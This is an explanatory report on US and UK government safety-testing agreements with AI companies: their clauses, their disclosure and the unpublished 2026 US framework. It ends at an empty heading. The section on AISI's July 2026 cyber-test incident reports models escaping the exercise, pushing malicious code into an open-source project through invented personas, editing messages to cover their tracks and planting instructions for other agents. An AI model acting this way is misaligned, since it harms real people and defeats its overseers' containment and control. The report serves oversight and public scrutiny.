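# Public and undisclosed safety-testing agreements between governments and AI companies

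## What is a government safety-testing agreement, and what can be disclosed about it?

A government safety-testing agreement is an arrangement in which an AI company lets a government body test its models for dangers, often before public release. The dangers are mostly ones governments already worry about, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Governments announce some of these agreements in press releases, publish a few in full, and withhold others or large parts of them. Here, "testing agreement" means any such arrangement, legally binding or not, and "state evaluator" means the government body that does the testing.

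### The American and British evaluators

The American evaluator is a small centre attached to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The following sections use the name CAISI, as do most of the documents about its agreements. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

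Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treats the renaming as a real shift in approach. AISI has no regulatory power.

### Why the evaluator needs the company's consent

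An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which most leading developers keep on computers they control. Before release, outsiders can't use the model unless the company gives them access. After release, they can use the product, but only with its safeguards on: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and account bans for users who keep making such requests. A government evaluator usually wants to know what the model could do if those safeguards failed, and only the company can turn them off.

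No statute in the United States or Britain obliges a developer to do any of this. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, arguing that AISI still depends on companies' goodwill. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the proposal. A few weeks later the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

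A government doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model whose weights are public, because anyone can download and test it. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST notes, and later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with public weights. But this kind of testing can't start until the model is released, so agreements exist mainly to secure access before release, known as "pre-deployment access".

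OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest descriptions of what a company gives government testers, both on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that what UK AISI received included unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor users, and it suspended the system that would normally have banned their accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a set of models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, which let testers develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. Anthropic also provided design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live scores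 from its filters.

Companies give government testers substantial staff time as well as access to their models. OpenAI's engineers met AISI's team about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special configurations for it to test. Anthropic had daily contact with the evaluators at critical stages. In return, the companies got help from testers with knowledge of weapons and intelligence work that few private firms have.

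Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and both describe cooperation that went well. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the two firms gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They can therefore learn a good deal about how a finished model behaves, but rather little about why it behaves that way.

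### The forms an agreement takes

Many testing agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of what two parties intend to do together and are usually not enforceable in court. One example is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months and is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. It deals mostly with public services and scientific research, and covers model access for AISI in part of one sentence. Both this memorandum and the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* are "without prejudice" to any existing or future binding agreements. That wording leaves room for a separate, enforceable contract on testing, but readers cannot tell from either text whether one exists.

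The American use of "MOU" is harder to interpret. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a table of the kinds of agreement the agency makes, describes an MOU as non-binding and lists only state agencies and public universities as the other party. Yet NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* used the term for the centre's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, reached in August 2024. The name alone is therefore weak evidence of what either side has promised.

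A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal and is based on a statute, GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*. A federal laboratory and an outside partner may both contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property to a joint project, but only the partner may contribute money. The agency must keep a record of every CRADA. CAISI signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data without exposing it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the project, which concerns ways of testing a system while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential. NIST's table also lists a lighter research collaboration agreement, with a simplified plan and no outside funding, and a plain nondisclosure agreement for exchanging confidential information.

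The statute distinguishes CRADAs from procurement contracts, which offer another route to testing. A government that buys an AI system can make testing a condition of the sale. This gives it leverage that it would lack as only an evaluator, but only over products it might buy. In March 2026, the GSA, which handles much federal purchasing, began working with CAISI on ways to measure AI systems before other agencies use them.

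The loosest arrangements are informal understandings. Anthropic says its work with the two evaluators began as "initial consultations" and became an ongoing partnership. Testing arranged by phone or email leaves no agreement to publish, though the testing itself may be serious.

Finally, a government can write one common framework and invite companies to opt in, as the White House did with the voluntary framework it completed in August 2026. The White House did not release the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Disclosure matters more with a common framework, because a single text may set the terms for every company that joins.

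### What the clauses settle

Whatever the form, the parties have much the same questions to answer, and a carefully drafted agreement gives each its own clause.

The access clause sets which models and versions the evaluator can access, and how long before release. Public descriptions of this clause usually give little detail. The 2024 American announcement promised access to "major new models" before and after release, and the Google DeepMind memorandum promises "priority technical access". Neither phrase specifies a number of days, though an evaluator with two months can run very different tests from one with two days.

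An agreement's scope is the set of risks the evaluator may look for. CAISI's current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, stresses "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The British memorandum with Google DeepMind is broader, covering economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. Scope can also grow during an agreement. OpenAI's work with CAISI started with what its models could do and later extended to security flaws in its products.

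A confidentiality clause sets who may see the information a company hands over and how long they must keep it confidential. For a CRADA, much of this is already set by statute. The statute forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It also lets the laboratory protect the project's results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. This second rule is important for AI testing because it can cover the government's own findings.

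Security clauses used to cover theft of the model or of the evaluator's test questions, but they now also have to cover the model's behaviour. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an AI agent that took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test, and in October 2026 it described changes to the security of its evaluations. An agreement therefore needs to specify who builds the sealed test environment, who monitors it, and whom to contact if containment fails.

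Intellectual property terms matter when government testers invent something. Testers working on Anthropic's safeguards, for example, built automated tools that improve their own attacks, which are valuable to the company, its rivals and criminals. Under the standard terms in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), each side may own what its employees create, and the company gets the first option to license inventions made by NIST's staff. A non-binding MOU may leave ownership and licensing unsettled.

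An agreement can also cover how test results are used. The evaluator will want to share findings with other parts of government, and the company will want to know how widely they will be shared. CAISI convenes a taskforce on national security testing with members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and evaluators from across government may join its tests. Under the 2024 agreements, the US institute was also expected to work closely with the British institute on feedback to companies, so findings could be shared abroad. A stricter clause would specify the consequences of a bad result, such as a delayed launch. The memorandum with Google DeepMind has no such clause, though it states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for government work.

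The two sides' interests conflict most over publication. The publication clause may let the evaluator publish freely, give the company some days to read a draft and ask for cuts, or give it a veto. Practice varies even within one institute. In September 2026, AISI published a finding unfavorable to OpenAI, reporting that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, as The Star reported. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

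An exit clause sets how long the agreement lasts and how either side can leave. If the agreement is non-binding, a company can just stop cooperating, so the practical questions are what happens to copies of documents, unfinished tests and unpublished findings. Terms can also change while an agreement is in force. The 2024 American agreements continue under "updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

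### Six things that can be open or closed

A government can disclose six separate things about a safety-testing agreement: that it exists, who the parties are, its text, the test methods, the results, and what anyone did about the results. Calling the whole agreement "secret" or "public" is therefore usually too crude.

An agreement's existence can be public even when its parties are not. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic "and others", which discloses that further agreements exist without naming the companies. An agreement is an "announced agreement" when its existence and parties are both public, and becomes a "published agreement" once people can read the text, with or without passages removed. "Undisclosed" can refer to the existence, the parties or the terms, so each use needs to specify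 which is missing.

An agreement's text may be public without describing the testing itself. The Google DeepMind memorandum, for example, contains no methods or results. Methods are the test questions, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a failure. An evaluator can outline them without publishing the questions. Published results range from a full report to a count of evaluations. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not name any of the models.

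Disclosures can also cover what happened after the testing, which people overlook. So far, this information has come from the companies. OpenAI reported that it fixed, within one business day, two flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic reported that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards. These reports are useful, but each company chose which findings to describe, and outsiders have no full list to compare them with.

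An invented case shows how some of the six can be public while others stay undisclosed. Suppose a government testing office and a company called Larkspur AI announce in a joint press release that they have signed an agreement for the office to test Larkspur's models before launch. They do not release the text. In June the office tests a new model with secret questions and finds that the filter against weapons questions fails one time in five. It tells Larkspur, which repairs part of the fault and launches the model in July, truthfully saying that the government has tested it. The public knows that an agreement exists and who signed it, but not how long the test lasted, what the office asked, how the model did, or that part of the fault remains.

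### Unpublished, confidential, classified

These three words describe different obstacles, though people often use them interchangeably. An unpublished document is one that nobody has released, whether for a strong reason, a weak one or only out of habit, and its holder could usually publish it at any time. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the US government has declined to release key documents on its August 2026 framework. That refusal alone does not show that the documents are secret in any stricter sense.

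An evaluator who receives confidential information owes a duty to whoever supplied it. For example, a company shares the design of its filters on the understanding that the evaluator will not pass it on, and a contract or statute may back that understanding. The company can normally release the evaluator from the duty, and the duty may expire, as the five-year protection for CRADA results does. The duty covers only particular information, so a trade secret on one page of a document is a reason to redact that page rather than withhold the whole document.

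Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as a national security secret. Only people with clearance may see it, even if the company consents to publication. The CRADA statute's principles for contractor-run laboratories list classified information separately from "unclassified sensitive information" and require agencies to safeguard both.

A single AI testing agreement can involve unclassified, classified and confidential information. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. An unclassified MOU could therefore govern a classified test of a model whose design is confidential. Withholding the MOU itself would still require a separate reason.

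## Which agreements have been announced, and what do the announcements leave out?

The US government has announced testing agreements with five AI companies but does not appear to have released the text of any. Britain has published memoranda with several companies, but these contain almost nothing about testing, and the access agreements held by Britain's AISI remain unpublished. The two countries differ more in how much they publish about test results. AISI regularly publishes findings about named models, including some that embarrass it. Its US counterpart, CAISI, had published little about American models even before the White House reportedly told it to stop.

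### The American agreements

NIST announced the first two agreements, separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The announcement briefly describes the access the companies promised and the purpose of the agreements, which was joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. It uses one description for both agreements, so readers can't tell whether the companies accepted the same terms. NIST did not attach the text, and neither company appears to have released it since. The public therefore doesn't know how many days the testers get, what they have to keep confidential, whether they may publish, or how either side can end the agreement.

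On 5 May 2026, NIST disclosed in a single sentence that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships "to reflect CAISI's directives from the secretary of commerce and America's AI Action Plan". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, interpreted this as a reference to the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place or which terms had changed.

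The two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 the institute wrote about "safe and trustworthy" AI and tied its evaluations to President Biden's executive order, while in 2026 the centre wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition". This change does not necessarily mean the companies have new obligations, and outsiders would need both versions of the agreements to check.

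The May announcement also introduced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is somewhat more informative than the 2024 announcement. For instance, NIST disclosed that developers "frequently" hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. It also said that officials had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. That could mean that CAISI can add a new kind of test without reopening negotiations, or that the agreements commit the parties to little.

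Of the three companies, only Microsoft said much about what it had agreed to. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. They would develop shared datasets and procedures so that others could repeat the tests. Microsoft promised to share what it learned, but published no terms. Google declined to comment on its agreement and xAI did not immediately respond, according to Insurance Journal.

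The Commerce Department removed the notice of the three agreements from its website in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A June Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, gives a partial reason, citing people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI testing. The removal took down the government's own statement of what it had agreed to, which was the nearest thing to a public text. The agreements were still publicly known because the press had already reported them and Microsoft had described its own.

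### The British memoranda

Britain looks more open at first because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published the full text of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on GOV.UK. It has also signed AI-related memoranda with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

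The word "testing" does not appear in any of the three texts. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mainly about using AI in public services, supporting start-ups and securing supply chains. In its one paragraph on AISI, the two sides state that they "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to hand over a model.

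The July 2025 memorandum between the UK government and OpenAI has a section on exchanging technical information, but every specific item in it is optional. The parties' work "may include" a new information-sharing programme with AISI, joint safety research and the development of safeguards. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the firmest wording, a promise of "priority technical access". That access is for joint research, and the text does not specify whether it begins before a model's release.

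In March 2026, an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan replied that the "full details" of the agreements were on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament, and gave examples of work under way, such as an assistant that Anthropic is building for government services. He named no measurable deliverables, but said that AISI helps to find vulnerabilities and that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of them before releasing their models. So testing before release does take place, and on some scale, but the published memoranda do not set out its terms.

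The agreements came after the companies had begun working with AISI. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published on the company's website. That was two years before the memorandum. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI likewise refer to existing partnerships with AISI.

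Isaac and Larter announced a separate research MOU between Google DeepMind and AISI on the same day that DSIT published the broader memorandum. The MOU covers shared access to the company's models and data, joint publications, and research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. AISI also announced it in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Both sides summarised the MOU, but neither appears to have published it. Google DeepMind's relationship with the British government therefore rests on at least a published memorandum, an unpublished research MOU and a testing arrangement whose form nobody has disclosed.

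For some other companies, the government won't confirm whether it tests their models. In January 2026 an MP noted that AISI had received Google's Gemini 3 before release and asked whether it had also received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He repeated the line in March when asked about AISI's assessment of xAI's model, Grok (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). These answers don't show whether Britain has any agreement with xAI or Meta.

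AISI's agreement with Microsoft dates from 5 May 2026, the same day as the American one. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, which is three short paragraphs and a link to Microsoft's post, describes research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. It doesn't mention access to Microsoft's models, but Microsoft said of the British and American agreements together that they included work to test its frontier models.

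AISI has also made agreements with other governments. Its list of posts includes one with the United States in April 2024, one with Australia's institute in May 2026, and a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. No company is a party to these, so they are not testing agreements in the sense used here. The US agreement still affects companies, because AISI described it as covering joint tests and shared access to models. A developer that gives a model to one evaluator might be giving it to both. Whether the developer must consent first depends on the unpublished agreements.

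### The September 2026 accord

The text of one recent American agreement is public. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted the document on Truth Social after the meeting, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

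The accord sets out four layers of control for each company. The first is internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The accord has no penalties, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

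None of the four layers involves a government evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the pact as one on internal controls, audits and board oversight, so it is a published safety agreement but not a testing agreement. About eight weeks earlier, the same White House had completed the August 2026 framework, which does cover government testing, and had decided not to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

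### What CAISI has published

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published at least five reports that named the model tested. Two of those reports came out of the 2024 agreements, and CAISI produced both jointly with its British counterpart. They covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, in December 2024.

The other three covered DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Chinese models with public weights that CAISI could test without an agreement. NIST did not specify whether its count of 40 evaluations includes such tests. If it does, the five named reports cover about one evaluation in eight. If the count includes only tests under agreements with companies, just two of the reports qualify, or about one in twenty.

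The choice of models affects what readers can learn from the reports. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. This finding is useful, but it is also one an American administration would be glad to publish. Without the unpublished evaluations, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. No written version of the instruction is public. The sources also described a dispute within the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security,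 while other officials thought the executive order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI continued to test models internally.

Despite the halt, CAISI (2026) and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment in July of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, within days of its launch. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. The order may have applied only to some reports, or officials may have made an exception for a foreign model tested with an ally, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

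Company documents might have filled some of the gap, since developers can publish what government testers found, as they did in September 2025. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* retells OpenAI's account of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts.

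By July 2026, the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out, possibly because their unpublished agreements with CAISI restrict what they can say about the tests.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a story from November, does not identify the members of Congress who asked in August why the reports had stopped, or quote their questions. One public letter from that month covers a related subject. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it decides to limit access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They complained of a "black-box" process and requested an answer within 30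 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They also called for a public framework set in statute. In a separate letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

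By November, CAISI's place in the government had also become unclear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's director in April had lasted only days, and his successor a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

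Critics told AP the new arrangement could let officials alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views are hard to test because an informal reporting line may leave no document showing who sees the centre's findings first or who can withhold them.

### What AISI has published

AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to an answer from Narayan on Parallel Parliament. Judging by their titles and summaries, its posts up to October 2026 named nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI and three Chinese models, but none from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI or Meta. AISI also publishes pooled results, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of evaluations. So most of what AISI learns about individual models stays private too,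 though it publishes much more about American models than CAISI does.

AISI's most revealing publication describes a test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Staff had given the models live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. In ten of the runs, a model left the exercise and acted against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, a detailed account of the institute's report.

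In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and it edited its earlier messages after someone publicly called out the activity. A human reviewer rejected the code. As part of the same effort, an agent sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI also recorded an agent planting instructions for other AI systems to pick up, and another leaving login details that agents in later runs found and reused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

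AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It named the models and disclosed its own part in the failure, including its decision to allow internet access. On 23 October it published a second investigation, and Anthropic released its own analysis the same day. AISI (2026) wrote that the incident caused no real-world harm, whereas Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true if the effects were small, but readers can compare the two descriptions only because AISI and Anthropic each published an account.

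Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The 17 actions that AISI attributed to Mythos 5 were therefore spread over several runs.

The episode seems inconsistent with the minister's answers. In March the government would not say whether AISI had assessed Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but in August AISI named two companies' models within a week of a serious security failure. Narayan had said in January that AISI aims to publish results where these sensitivities allow, which leaves the decision to be made case by case. No public text sets out who decides or whether the company has a say. The agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models are still unpublished, including any clause on whom AISI must notify when a test gets out of control.

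Parliament may still be unable to question AISI when it wants to, even if the institute is willing to publish. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September the committee's chair complained in a letter to AISI's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

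### How the agreements compare

The table scores each agreement on the six things a government can disclose. "None known" describes the public record in early December 2026, and a dash means the item does not apply because the document does not itself provide for testing. Britain's memoranda and AISI's testing arrangements have separate rows because the public texts are those of the memoranda, while the public results come from the testing arrangements. No row has both a public text and public test results.

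| Agreement | Existence | Parties | Text | Test methods | Results | Action taken on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic (2024, later renegotiated) | Public | Public | Unpublished | Partly public | One joint report, plus the company's account | Partly public, from Anthropic |
| US with OpenAI (2024, later renegotiated) | Public | Public | Unpublished | Partly public | One joint report, plus the company's account | Partly public, from OpenAI |
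| US with Google DeepMind (2026) | Public | Public | Unpublished | None known | None known | None known |
| US with Microsoft (2026) | Public | Public | Unpublished | Outline, from Microsoft | None known | None known |
| US with xAI (2026) | Public | Public | Unpublished | None known | None known | None known |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) | Public | Public | Public | – | – | – |
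| AISI testing with Anthropic | Public | Public | Unpublished | Partly public | Public for some models | Partly public |
| AISI testing with OpenAI | Public | Public | Unpublished | Partly public | Public for some models | Partly public |
| AISI testing with Google DeepMind | Public | Public | Unpublished | None known | No model named in the titles or summaries of AISI's posts | None known |
| AISI research MOU with Google DeepMind (2025) | Public | Public | Unpublished | – | – | – |
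| AISI with Microsoft (2026) | Public | Public | Unpublished | Outline only | None known | None known |
| AISI with xAI or Meta, if any | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unpublished | None known | None known | None known |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Public | Public | Public | – | – | – |

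## What is known about the unpublished US testing framework of August 2026?

The White House completed the framework by 1 August 2026 but does not appear to have published it. The executive order that called for it is public and outlines how it works. Developers may let the government examine their most capable models before release, and the head of an intelligence agency decides which models qualify. Almost everything else known about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Joining is legally voluntary, but that same summer the government made one company withdraw two models and got another to limit a release, so a developer deciding whether to join has more to consider than the framework's terms.

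### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, largely in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April a preview version had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials and companies then disagreed about how early the government should see new models. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed government access up to 90 days before release, and that the signed order allows 30. The companies had pushed for 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*.

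Tom's Hardware also mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory. Officials had dropped that requirement by May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* compared the May draft with the final order and found that both ruled out mandatory licensing.

Section 3 of the order covers testing, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. It put three bodies in charge, with a 60-day deadline: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI held the government's existing testing agreements with the developers.

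The process starts with a classified set of tests, which the order calls a "benchmarking process". Agencies use it to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The director presumably also decides whether individual models exceed it, although the order's phrase "such a determination" literally refers to the threshold. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though biological and chemical weapons are part of CAISI's remit.

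A developer may then ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order lists these subjects but leaves the specific conditions to the framework.

The 30 days run to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Much of the press coverage, including the reports in Business Standard and NDTV, wrongly describes them as a period before public release. Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early, for example so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If these partners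 use a model for several weeks before everyone else, the government may first see it well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum with no minimum, so a two-day review would also comply with the order.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. That could matter commercially, because a partner gets to use a powerful model before its competitors can.

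Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before they go on sale. Section 3 cannot be used to create such a requirement, but Section 5 of the same order preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

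### Which parts the order classifies

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process, so the tests are secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the threshold is secret too, which is a reasonable reading because agencies set it through that process. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning what score led to that decision.

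The order does not classify the framework, although Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* incorrectly reported that it explicitly called for a classified one. According to Axios, a White House official treated the document as unclassified when defending the decision not to publish it. The order does not require publication either, so the administration was free to decide. A classified annex may exist, but no public account mentions one.

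### Completion and the meeting of 4 August

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On Monday 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been ready on time, and an official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Neither account includes any of the terms.

White House staff went through the document the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor reported before the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. That seems inconsistent with three of them having commented on a draft, though they may have seen the draft but not the final version. Forlini described the document at the meeting as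 a draft and could not establish whether it was final, but a later Axios story, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, calls it the final copy. The claim that the framework was complete by 1 August therefore depends on what White House officials told reporters.

According to the sources in that later Axios story, the companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the text and have since had to rely largely on memory. If so, some companies expected to follow the framework may not have a copy of it. Their lawyers would be unable to check a clause, and companies that remember a term differently would have no text to consult.

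Companies that the White House did not invite know even less. Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

On 7 August the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked several federal agencies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). The text has since become the subject of a lawsuit. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

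### What unnamed sources say the framework contains

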